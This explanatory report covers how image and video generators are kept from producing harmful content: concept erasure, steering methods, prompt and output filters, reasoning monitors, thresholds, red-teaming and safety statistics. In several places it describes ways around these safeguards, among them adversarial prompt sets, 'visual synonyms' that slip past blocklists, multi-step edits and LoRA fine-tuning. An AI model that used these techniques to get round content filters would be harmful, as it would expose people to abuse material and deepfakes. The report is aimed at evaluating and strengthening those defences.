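Steering happens while the program runs, so someone with the model's files can switch it off. Concept erasure changes the model's parameters instead. One early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), continues training until a word such as "nudity" moves the model's output away from the concept. Concept ablation trains the model to treat the unwanted concept like a harmless one. RECE, from 2024, searches for other inputs that still produce the erased concept and edits the model to block those too.

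*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) compares these approaches on adversarial prompts for nudity and introduces DSC, a steering method that is added to an existing one. At each denoising step, DSC estimates how strongly the image is moving towards unsafe content and how much a correction would damage the rest of it. It then applies a strong correction, a gentler one, or none beyond the existing safeguard. SAFREE, the other existing safeguard in the comparison, removes the parts of the prompt's numerical form that are closest to unsafe concepts. The table gives the share of images that a nudity detector flagged for three sets of prompts. The last column is FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better.

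| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 |
| ESD (erasure) | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.4 |
| RECE (erasure) | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 |
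| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 |

On the hardest set, both erasure methods still let through more than 60% of attacks, and RECE made the pictures noticeably worse. DSC did much better and added only about 0.16 seconds per image to SAFREE. Images followed harmless prompts slightly less closely than without any safeguard.

I would still be cautious about the lowest figures. The Ring-A-Bell set has only 79 prompts, so 2.5% is two images. Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, although a smaller test on Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar result (27.8% with SAFREE, 3.8% with DSC added). The prompts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about DSC could look for new ones. In a separate test of seven kinds of harmful content, violence remained the most common after DSC, at 14.6%.

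### Turning a bad request into a safe picture

A developer can try to return a picture that keeps the acceptable part of a bad request instead of blocking the whole request. *InGuard* does this without changing the generator's weights and combines it with two ordinary checks.

A small classifier first checks the prompt's embeddings, the numbers that the generator's own text encoder produces from the prompt. It blocks the worst requests and passes the harmless ones. For those in between, the system replaces each word in turn to measure how much it contributes to the unsafe meaning. It then edits the embeddings of the most suspicious words, removing the parts that match any of 34 unwanted concepts, including nudity, blood and five cartoon characters. In the published examples, this adds clothes to people and turns a gory scene into a medical one.

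A second classifier checks the picture about halfway through generation. The models in this test predict a direction v from noise to the finished image, so the program can estimate the result early:

estimated final latent = current latent + (1 − t) · v,

where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished). If the estimate looks unsafe, the program stops and saves at least half of the denoising steps.

The Alibaba team used 10,000 prompts to compare InGuard with a conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished image. In the table, "Safe" is the share of all requests that ended without an unsafe image. "Harmless requests affected" is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked or visibly altered.

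| Generator | Safe, no safeguards | Safe, ordinary filters | Safe, InGuard | Harmless requests affected, ordinary filters | Harmless requests affected, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2 klein base 9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
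| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

Ordinary filters were almost as safe as InGuard, so its main advantage is that it interferes less with harmless requests. Blocked requests count as safe, so the figures near 98% do not mean that the system usually finds a good substitute. Rewriting alone made 30% to 68% of the unsafe images safe, depending on the generator. Alibaba trained the classifiers on prompts made by the same process as the test prompts, which probably improved the results. The team lists resistance to deliberately reworded prompts as future work.

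Like OpenAI with Images 2.0, Black Forest Labs trained safer responses into the model itself, fine-tuning its FLUX.2 models in several rounds to suppress NCII and child abuse material. Raters judged the outputs and recorded how the model avoided the request, for instance by ignoring part of the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring the forbidden part. The company used these records to adjust the next round. The fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

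### Why this matters most for open-weight models

A company that finds a weakness in a hosted generator can add a filter the same day. Users of an open-weight model can leave that filter out. The company can publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Some of those copies run on ordinary home computers. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open-weight model that needs a graphics card with only 8 GB of memory.

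Safeguards in the weights are harder to remove, but further training has become accessible. The FLUX 3 release includes a base version intended for further training, with support from the first day for LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a model a new style or subject. LoRAs can also teach it forbidden content. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its FLUX.2 safety tests did not measure resistance to this kind of change. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs, which is plausible but untested.

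### What open-weight developers report

Black Forest Labs gives the most detail on safety among the open-weight developers considered here. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack all five FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts aimed at NCII and child abuse material. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0 had the most. The company doesn't state how often attacks succeeded on any model, so the rate for FLUX.2 could still be high enough to be a serious problem. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, similarly reports "high resilience" in a final test of about 2,800 prompts but gives no percentage.

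The *InGuard* results suggest that this advantage is smaller for other content. On Alibaba's pornographic prompts, FLUX.2 klein base 9B produced unsafe images 30.5% of the time, against 51.7% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 76.9% for HunyuanImage-2.1, which is far less than a tenfold difference. Both findings can be true because Black Forest Labs concentrated its fine-tuning on real people and children, and most pornographic prompts involve neither.

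Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* describes filtered training data, along with structured evaluations and red-teaming done mostly in English, and advises developers to do their own tests. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* promises filtered data only for versions of Stable Diffusion that the company developed alone. Outsiders cannot easily check the filtering, because NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* page lists the training data's size, description, and collection and labeling methods as "Undisclosed". Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) is not much more specific. It says that the company takes steps to filter out harmful and illegal content, and that the data is a proprietary mix including usage and synthetic data.

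For Qwen-Image and the Hunyuan image models, the most useful safety figures come from two sets of tests outside their launch reports, one of them run by a competitor. Both cover only still images, so they give no figures for the video generators, Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. The InGuard paper lists video as future work.

### Licences as a safeguard

Developers can also use the licence to require safeguards they can no longer enforce technically. The non-commercial licence for FLUX.2 dev requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and Black Forest Labs includes filters with the model. The company says it may contact known users at random to check that they comply. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require paying customers to filter or review the output before they distribute it.

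This works best with identifiable businesses that have something to lose. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, recorded 223,253 downloads of FLUX.2 dev in one month, and the model's developer can only check on users it knows about. The developer can also ask websites to take down misused versions, but that does not remove copies on people's own computers.

The rules also differ within a model family. Black Forest Labs released the smallest FLUX.2 models, klein 4B and its base version, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require content filters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* lists forbidden uses, including NCII, but adds that nothing in the model card restricts or modifies the licence. The company reports that the klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests, which makes the looser terms easier to defend. But anyone deploying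 the 4B models has no contractual duty to add filters, so the safeguards in the weights may be the only ones.

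## How do the filters around a generator work?

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check every request and every result, regardless of what the model has learned to draw. Suppose a user of ChatGPT Images 2.5 uploads a photo of a man leaving an office and types "add handcuffs and two police officers". This example is invented, but the steps for checking it come from OpenAI's system card.

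### One request, step by step

Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. Handcuffs and police officers are normal in a crime drama, so these words would probably pass. The card does not make clear whether the model also checks the photo.

The monitor then examines all the text and images about to enter the generator. It analyses the photo and the prompt together for malicious edits. It could matter here that the man looks like a real person, because OpenAI wants to prevent fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. If the monitor detects a violation, generation stops.

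If the request passes, the generator makes the image and the monitor checks the result before the user sees it. This second check is necessary because a generator can add details that nobody requested, such as a bloodied face.

OpenAI also reviews some activity later, but the card describes this in detail only for biological misuse. Reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology flag suspicious conversations, human reviewers help judge them, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. For other content, the card mentions only "broader offline and online monitoring and enforcement", so it is hard to know whether anyone would notice a user who made a hundred fake arrest photos, each barely acceptable enough to pass.

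Several layers help because they make different mistakes. In tests of Images 2.0, OpenAI found that the prompt check and the image check each caught violations that the other missed. Two filters that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same violations. Images 2.5 uses the same monitor for uploads and finished images, so a gap in the monitor's training could weaken both checks.

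### Why a filter must check words and pictures together

The handcuffs request resembles Google's example of the caption "image of a pig" paired with a picture of a person from a marginalised group. Filters that check the prompt and the image separately could block the insult only by rejecting every request for a pig or rejecting ordinary portraits of people from that group. A filter that checks the prompt and image together can block the insult and still allow pictures of pigs and ordinary portraits.

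*Imagen 3* and Google's Veo 3 report both describe counting violations during development with a classifier that checks the prompt and output together. They mention the filters in finished products only briefly, so it's unclear whether those filters also check the two together.

In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to a product filter for the first Sora. It customised one of its GPT language models and gave it the prompt, any uploaded media and the output together, so that the model could detect forbidden combinations.

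### From blocklists to reasoning monitors

OpenAI has gradually moved from simple filters to language models. This table summarises the main checks in its system cards.

| Generator | Before generation | On the finished image or video |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Classifiers, blocklists, prompt rewriting | Image classifiers |
| Sora (2024) | The same, plus a customised GPT model for certain topics | Classifiers and the customised GPT model |
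| Sora 2 (2025) | Classifiers and blocklists | Classifiers for child abuse material, reasoning monitor |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Text classifiers, then reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Language-model policy check, then reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words that software compares with the prompt. It is fast and predictable, and a developer can add a word as soon as a problem appears. But it matches words without regard to context, so a ban on "blood" would also block "blood orange" and let "red liquid" through. OpenAI uses the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words like "red liquid" that can produce a forbidden picture, and found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were vulnerable to them. People can also work out what triggers a filter by trying many versions of a prompt, as testers did with Sora.

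Trained classifiers can recognise more than exact words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. OpenAI also offers outside developers a free classifier. Its results include an overall yes-or-no flag, a flag and a score for each category of harm, and whether the text or the image triggered a flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

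Classifiers like this run quickly and take little compute, but they learn the policy's rules only from examples, so they must be retrained when the rules change. They can also miss visual synonyms if they check only the prompt, which is one reason OpenAI added checks on the finished image.

A reasoning monitor takes a written policy and the content to be checked, then writes out its reasoning and a decision. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Staff can then edit the policy faster than they could retrain a classifier. A written policy should also help with exceptions, such as a hate symbol in a history poster, because it can state them directly. OpenAI used Safety Reasoner for image generation and Sora 2, and the monitors in the 2026 cards are probably versions of it.

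The main drawback of reasoning monitors is the computing power they need, which was as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's 2025 launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight version of Safety Reasoner.

For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore combines the two methods. A small classifier with high recall selects content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. This saves a lot of computing power, but content the classifier misses never gets the more careful check.

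Slow checks are easier to fit into video generation because a clip takes at least a few seconds to generate. OpenAI used that time to run Sora's GPT-based filter without making the user wait longer.

### Rewriting the prompt

A system can rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it, as OpenAI's did with DALL·E 3 and Sora. The language model that rewrote Sora's prompts removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and gave people specific attributes. This rewriting served safety, but it was also partly meant to improve Sora's videos.

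The user may not know that the program has changed the request. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* also reports that OpenAI acknowledged rewriting can contain social biases or create new ones. For example, if a user asks for "a doctor" and the program adds an age and a skin colour, any pattern in those additions will affect everyone who makes a similar request.

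Rewriting seems to have worked well alongside other filters. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's combination of rewriting, blocklists and an output classifier reduced images of public figures to zero in a test with 500 synthetic prompts, but the test doesn't show how much rewriting contributed. Removing a name also helps little if the rest of the description identifies the person or the user uploads a photo of them. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not list rewriting among their filters.

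### Where to set the threshold

To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, the developer must choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks something. In this invented example, a classifier gives each of 1,000 requests a score from 0 to 1. Of these requests, 100 are forbidden and 900 are acceptable.

| Block at this score or above | Forbidden requests blocked | Forbidden requests missed | Acceptable requests blocked |
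|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 12 more acceptable ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 6 more forbidden requests but wrongly blocks another 140. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. A developer might accept 140 wrongly blocked requests to stop 6 images of child abuse, but not to stop 6 gory cartoons.

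Adding another layer can involve the same trade-off. In tests for the GPT-4o image addendum, OpenAI (2025) first used only prompt and output blocking, then also let the chat model refuse requests. Unsafe results fell by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusals more than doubled, from 5.9% to 14.4%. The test requests came from people trying to break the system, so even the acceptable ones were probably borderline, and ordinary users would have been refused less often. Giving a filter more information, such as the photo as well as the prompt, could reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do.

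Developers also set different thresholds for different situations. Sora's were stricter for uploaded images than for typed prompts. After seeing its test results, OpenAI tightened them further for uploads that included people. If a text request seemed to involve someone under 18, Sora applied much stricter limits to sexual, violent and self-harm content. OpenAI also filtered the public Explore page more heavily so that its videos would suit a wide audience.

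For Sora 2, OpenAI added stricter limits for users who might be under 18. If an uploaded image or video seemed to show a minor, OpenAI restricted anything made from it even more tightly. The public feed was meant to be suitable for teenagers, whatever the user's age. These rules depend on estimates of age, so an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager gets a more restricted product.

This makes outside tests harder to compare. Someone who types prompts from an adult's account may face looser filters than someone who uploads a photo from a teenager's account. A test from launch week may also be out of date a few months later, because OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in real use.

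### What outside developers can change

Businesses that use a generator through its API often get controls that app users do not. Google's documentation for Imagen explains these controls in the most detail. *ImagenSafetySettings interface*, a page from Google's app development platform Firebase, describes all Imagen models as deprecated and recommends the Gemini image models instead, but the Imagen settings are still a useful example.

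According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, customers can choose how strictly to filter sensitive output. A separate setting controls whether Imagen may generate people, faces and children. Firebase lists four filter levels for Imagen. Google restricts access to the loosest, which blocks very little, and customers may need Google to approve their purpose first. To change other safety thresholds, customers have to ask their Google Cloud account team. For Gemini models, Firebase's *Understand and use safety settings* shows developers how to set a separate threshold for each category, such as a stricter one for hate speech than for harassment.

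Imagen's thresholds apply to confidence scores, which estimate how likely something is to belong to a category, not necessarily how harmful it is. A clear picture of a mild fist fight could get a higher score for violence than a horrifying picture that is hard to make out. Google Cloud can also give customers scores for topics it doesn't filter, including health, but it doesn't share the scores from some of its more sensitive filters.

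Google Cloud's page on Gemini image models lists which filters act on the prompt and which act on the image. The filters for hate, sexual content and violence act on both. The filters for "dangerous content" and personal information act only on the prompt, so if a home address appeared in the image but not in the prompt, another safeguard would have to catch it.

Gemini image models can also refuse a request themselves. The developer then usually receives a text reply with the code for a normal finish instead of a filter's error code. Counting only error codes will therefore underestimate how often the system rejects requests.

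A looser general setting does not loosen every filter. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google forum, mkcoder described asking for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Imagen blocked the request even though mkcoder had chosen to block only content with high scores. It returned the error code that Google lists for celebrities, so the filter may have treated this very common name as a reference to someone famous.

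OpenAI offers less choice. When it opened its first GPT image model to developers, OpenAI said the API had the same safeguards as ChatGPT, but added a moderation setting with two values, "auto" and the less restrictive "low". OpenAI's more recent API reference still lists these two values and no way to turn moderation off. Developers may also have to verify their organisation before using the models, according to OpenAI's API guide *Image generation*.

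*API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that the API on "low" rejected requests that ChatGPT always accepted, even though one would expect that setting to allow more than ChatGPT does. A single complaint is weak evidence, and the cause is unclear. For example, ChatGPT's language model may have reworded the requests before passing them to the generator. The Images 2.5 card gives no separate safety results for ChatGPT and the API, so a business that plans to use the API would need to test it directly.

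## Who tests a generator before release, and how?

Before customers get access to a generator, the developer tests it and its filters, partly through red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues trace OpenAI's use of outside testers back to DALL·E 2. They find outsiders especially useful for new kinds of system, when no reliable benchmark exists yet and it is unclear what a good one would measure.

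Outside testers also know things that a company's own staff may not. For DALL·E 3, the most relevant experience was with misleading images and biased depictions of people. OpenAI finds some of its testers through its Red Teaming Network, a group of experts from various fields whom it recruited through an open call.

### The Sora campaign

OpenAI tested Sora in two stages. In early 2024, testers tried the model without the safeguards planned for the product. From September into December, external testers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations in the product while OpenAI was still changing its safeguards. OpenAI published the system card on 9 December, so there was little time to fix anything found in the last round of testing.

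Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much harmful content the filters will have to stop, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that these results can become obsolete once the developer adds safeguards. Testing the finished product, with its safeguards in place, shows what harmful content still gets past them.

Sora's testers tried to produce sexual content, violence, self-harm, illegal content and misinformation, using both plain requests and requests designed to get past the filters. They uploaded many kinds of images and videos, including some of public figures. They also tested the tools for editing clips (storyboards, recut, remix and blend), alone and in combination.

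They found several kinds of gap:

- The setting or wording of a prompt could weaken the protection against sexual content.
- A harmless upload could become an erotic, violent or deepfake video.
- Some forbidden videos were impossible to make with one prompt but possible over several steps.

The last gap is a particular problem for a product with editing tools, because a filter that checks each request separately might allow every step. In response to the campaign, OpenAI adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, and strengthened its checks on uploads.

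OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 15,000 generations broke its policy, or which gaps were still open at launch. The rate of violations under the final version of the safeguards would have been useful, though a single rate for the whole campaign would have mixed several versions. The card's acknowledgements list 20 testers and one organisation, the data company Scale AI, whose share of the testing is unknown.

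### Google's four kinds of evaluation

In its report on Veo 2, the predecessor of Veo 3, Google separates tests by who runs them and what the results are for.

| Evaluation | Who runs it | What they test with | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Google staff, while building the model | Internal and external benchmarks | The team building the model |
| Assurance | A Google group outside that team | Held-out datasets | Those who decide on release; model and product teams get the main findings |
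| Red-teaming | Specialist internal teams and recruited participants | Attacks they devise | Staff who work on safeguards and the other evaluations |
| External | Independent expert groups | Methods they design themselves | The internal team and governance groups |

Development evaluations use automated scores, which quickly show the team whether a new version is safer than the last. Because the team may gradually adapt the model to these tests, Google keeps the assurance datasets separate from the data used for training and development. A model that has only learned to handle familiar prompts should do worse on the held-out ones.

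Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results before launch and decides whether to release the model. Products that will use the model also go through separate safety reviews. The assurance group is independent of the people who built the model but not of Google.

The external groups are more independent. For Veo 2, they came from universities, civil society and business, and Google paid them for their time. They had access before general release, chose their own methods and wrote their own reports, although Google DeepMind's experts were available to discuss methods and findings. The groups also gave Google their raw material, such as prompts and the model's responses. In some subject areas they did only high-level testing.

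Google can use this arrangement to find problems its own staff missed, but the public learns much less from it because Google neither names the groups nor summarises their findings.

### What changed between Veo 2 and Veo 3

In the Veo 3 report, Google again announces "four forms of evaluation" but lists only three: development evaluations, assurance evaluations and red-teaming. The descriptions of each form then go from red-teaming to product deployment without a section on external evaluations. Google doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the report doesn't establish whether independent groups tested Veo 3.

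Much of the remaining text on evaluation is the same in the Veo 2 and Veo 3 reports, but the sections on content safety differ. For Veo 2, Google tested text prompts with an adversarial dataset but tested image-to-video only through exploratory red-teaming, because it understood the possible harms less well. For Veo 3, it used large adversarial datasets for both kinds of input and added deepfakes to the list of harms, which looks like an improvement.

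Google found "low violation rates across all categories" for Veo 2 with filters on. For Veo 3, Google reports that testing revealed policy violations and potential abuse, and that it mitigated "specific issues" before launch, but it doesn't say whether other issues remained. Google gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Veo 3 did worse than Veo 2 or the tests were harder.

### Automated red-teaming

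In automated red-teaming, a program writes the attacks, and often another program grades the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. It used its content policies to generate thousands of synthetic conversations, with and without uploaded images, that tested each part of the policies. This produced more material than human testing did. For erotic content, OpenAI had 927 synthetic examples and 364 from people.

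The safeguards scored similarly on both sets, which OpenAI took as further evidence that they worked consistently. That is reasonable for harms the policy already covers, but a program that writes its tests from a policy is unlikely to find harms the policy leaves out. Human testers sometimes find such harms. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, describe how testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for that problem.

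Automation also reduces the number of people who have to look at disturbing material. Red-teamers have to think like attackers and view harmful content, which can cause psychological harm. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

In its May 2026 model card for the video generator Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind lists automated red-teaming as a way to test the model "dynamically" and at scale. It also lists fixed tests and human red-teaming by specialists outside the development team. It doesn't explain how the automated attacks were chosen, how many there were or what they revealed. The card doesn't mention external evaluators, but Google says its list of tests is incomplete, so some may have taken part.

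According to that card, Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video, but Google restricted this ability while it worked out how to offer it safely. This is the card's most informative safety statement because, unlike the list of test types, it identifies a specific risk that Google had not yet solved.

### Turning attacks into repeatable tests

Red-teaming with human testers is expensive, so developers reuse the testers' prompts. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes red-teaming as a way to build benchmarks and safety evaluations that the company can reuse and improve.

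In an early example, testers of DALL·E 3 found safety gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, according to Ahmad and colleagues. OpenAI gave the testers' prompts to GPT-4 as examples and had it write many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably. This evaluation did not check the finished images.

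For Sora 2, OpenAI tested the finished videos as well. The process had four steps:

1. Red-teamers wrote thousands of adversarial prompts, which OpenAI sorted by policy area and type of use.
2. OpenAI ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, meaning a version that tries to fulfil requests without safety training to hold it back.
3. OpenAI graded the resulting videos and turned the collection into an automated test.
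4. It ran the product's filters on the video frames, captions and audio transcripts to see which videos they blocked.

The helpful-only version is useful for testing filters because it can produce the many forbidden videos the test needs. If the ordinary model had refused most of the prompts, OpenAI would have learned little about its filters. The published results cover both recall and over-refusal.

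A fixed set of prompts lets a developer check whether an update has made the safeguards worse, but it can't replace a person who sees a request fail and tries something else. OpenAI acknowledges part of this limitation in the Images 2.5 card, which says the findings apply to a fixed test set.

OpenAI wrote its own test prompts for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. Neither model's card describes a campaign with outside red-teamers. The only individual tester either card mentions is a bioweapons expert whom OpenAI asked to judge certain images from Images 2.0. OpenAI may have used other testers without mentioning them.

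### What readers can learn without the numbers

The amount of detail about testing varies widely, and newer documents do not always have more.

| Document | Testers | Amount of testing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (2024) | 20 named people and Scale AI | More than 15,000 generations, September to December | Kinds of gap and changes made; some scores |
| GPT-4o images (2025) | Red Teaming Network and Scale AI | Thousands of conversations | Scores |
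| Veo 2 | Internal teams, recruited participants, external groups | Not stated | "Low" violation rates |
| Veo 3 (2025) | Internal teams, recruited participants | Not stated | Violations found, some issues fixed |
| Sora 2 (2025) | Red Teaming Network | Thousands of prompts | Scores |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Specialist teams outside model development | Not stated | Not stated |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | No red-teamers mentioned | Not stated | Scores |

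A bare statement that red-teaming took place is still somewhat useful because it commits the company to a factual claim. A list of topics also shows which harms the company considered, so outsiders can ask why an obvious one is missing.

Readers can learn almost nothing about a product's safety from a statement that red-teamers found weaknesses and the company fixed issues before launch. One company might hire five people for a weekend and fix all three problems they find. Another might hire 50 people for three months and fix 380 of the 400 problems they find. Both could truthfully make that statement. The second product would have 20 known problems left, but it may well be safer, because the first company did so little testing.

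A count of failures needs to come with the number of attempts. If a generator fails on a random request with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. So 30 requests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 10%, while 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. Red-teamers don't choose requests at random, so the formula can't turn their results into a failure rate, but a report of "no serious problems" still means little without the number of attempts.

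Even a count of failures depends on the company's judgement. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a testing campaign, OpenAI's staff have to decide whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy applies, they consider writing a new one or changing how the model should behave. A tester might therefore report an example as harmful when the company does not count it as a violation.

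### Why developers withhold details

The strongest reason for secrecy is that describing a successful attack can help others repeat it. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard and recommend responsible disclosure and strict control over who can see such findings. The danger is greatest when a technique works but few people know about it. Publishing assurance prompts would also let developers train on them, deliberately or by accident, which holding them out is meant to prevent. Companies also have intellectual property to protect, which Ahmad and colleagues give as one reason to use internal testers in some cases.

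These are good reasons to withhold prompts and working techniques, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of testers, their hours or the share of reported problems that the company fixed. An attacker gains little from learning that 50 people spent 2,000 hours testing a generator. A count of unfixed problems is more sensitive if it points to a particular weakness, but a developer could give totals for broad categories or delay publication. The Veo reports and the Gemini Omni Flash card don't explain why they lack such figures.

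Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer might disclose which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The Sora card covers much of this without publishing a usable attack. Ahmad and colleagues don't list the number of unsolved problems among these details. However, they argue that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers, and outsiders would probably need to know which risks remained at release to hold a company to account.

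## What do the published safety figures measure?

A high safety score can mean that the generator rarely produces harmful output, that the filters work well, or that the test prompts were easy. OpenAI published the counts behind its percentages for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so readers can work out how much the generator and the filters each contributed to the score.

### From 685 bad images to 27

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images in instant mode, which uses no extra reasoning or web searches. An automated grader marked 685 of them (22.0%) as policy violations. OpenAI then checked whether each filter layer would have stopped those 685. The prompt layer screens the request, and the image layer screens the finished picture.

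The image layer caught 598 images and the prompt layer caught 529. The prompt layer caught 60 that the image layer missed, so together they caught 658. Of these, 469 were caught by both layers and 129 by the image layer alone.

| | Image layer caught it | Image layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

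OpenAI's two main figures come from these counts:

- Recall is 658 / 685 = 96.1%.
- Safe output is (3,112 − 27) / 3,112 = 99.1%.

Safe output is higher because it includes the 2,427 images that never broke the policy. Even with no filters, it would have been 78%. It also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If OpenAI had added 3,112 harmless prompts, safe output would have risen to 99.6% without any change to the product, while recall would have stayed the same.

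Neither figure measures how often the filters block acceptable images. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 2,427 harmless images the filters would have blocked, though it did report over-refusal for GPT-4o's image generator a year earlier.

With 27 misses in 685 images, the recall figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 94.3% to 97.3%, if one treats the images as a random sample of violations of this kind.

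### Do the two layers miss the same images?

The image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 20 images (12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%) would have gotten past both layers, but 27 did.

The prompt layer is clearly useful as a second check, since it caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image layer missed. That is 69%, not far below its 77% for all violating images. The layers may share a few blind spots, but the evidence is borderline. A chi-squared test gives a probability of about 5% for a gap this large if the layers were independent.

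### Why thinking mode has lower recall but similar safety

OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either layer (recall) | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
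| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed a much larger share of the violating images in thinking mode, but there were far fewer of these images to catch. The share of all images that are both unsafe and undetected is

violating share × share missed,

which is 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87% in instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84% in thinking mode. For practical purposes, these are the same.

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating images to training the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures. This training probably also explains the lower recall, although the card doesn't address that. If the model handles the most blatant requests itself, the violations left for the filters will be less obvious. The large drop for the prompt layer fits this explanation.

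Comparing two sets of filters by recall is therefore fair only if both are applied to the same images. A developer could even raise its recall by releasing a model that generates more blatant pornography, because those images are easy for the filters to catch.

In thinking mode, the layers' mistakes look almost unrelated, since there were 58 shared misses and 56 would be expected by chance. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once because the first run produced few violations, so several of the 464 images may come from the same prompt. That makes the 87.5% less certain than the number of images suggests.

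### Did Images 2.5 get safer?

For the September 2026 card, OpenAI tested two versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. An unsafe image reached the user for 1.64% of prompts with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst. None of these differences is statistically significant, including the one-third reduction from Images 2.0 to Sunburst.

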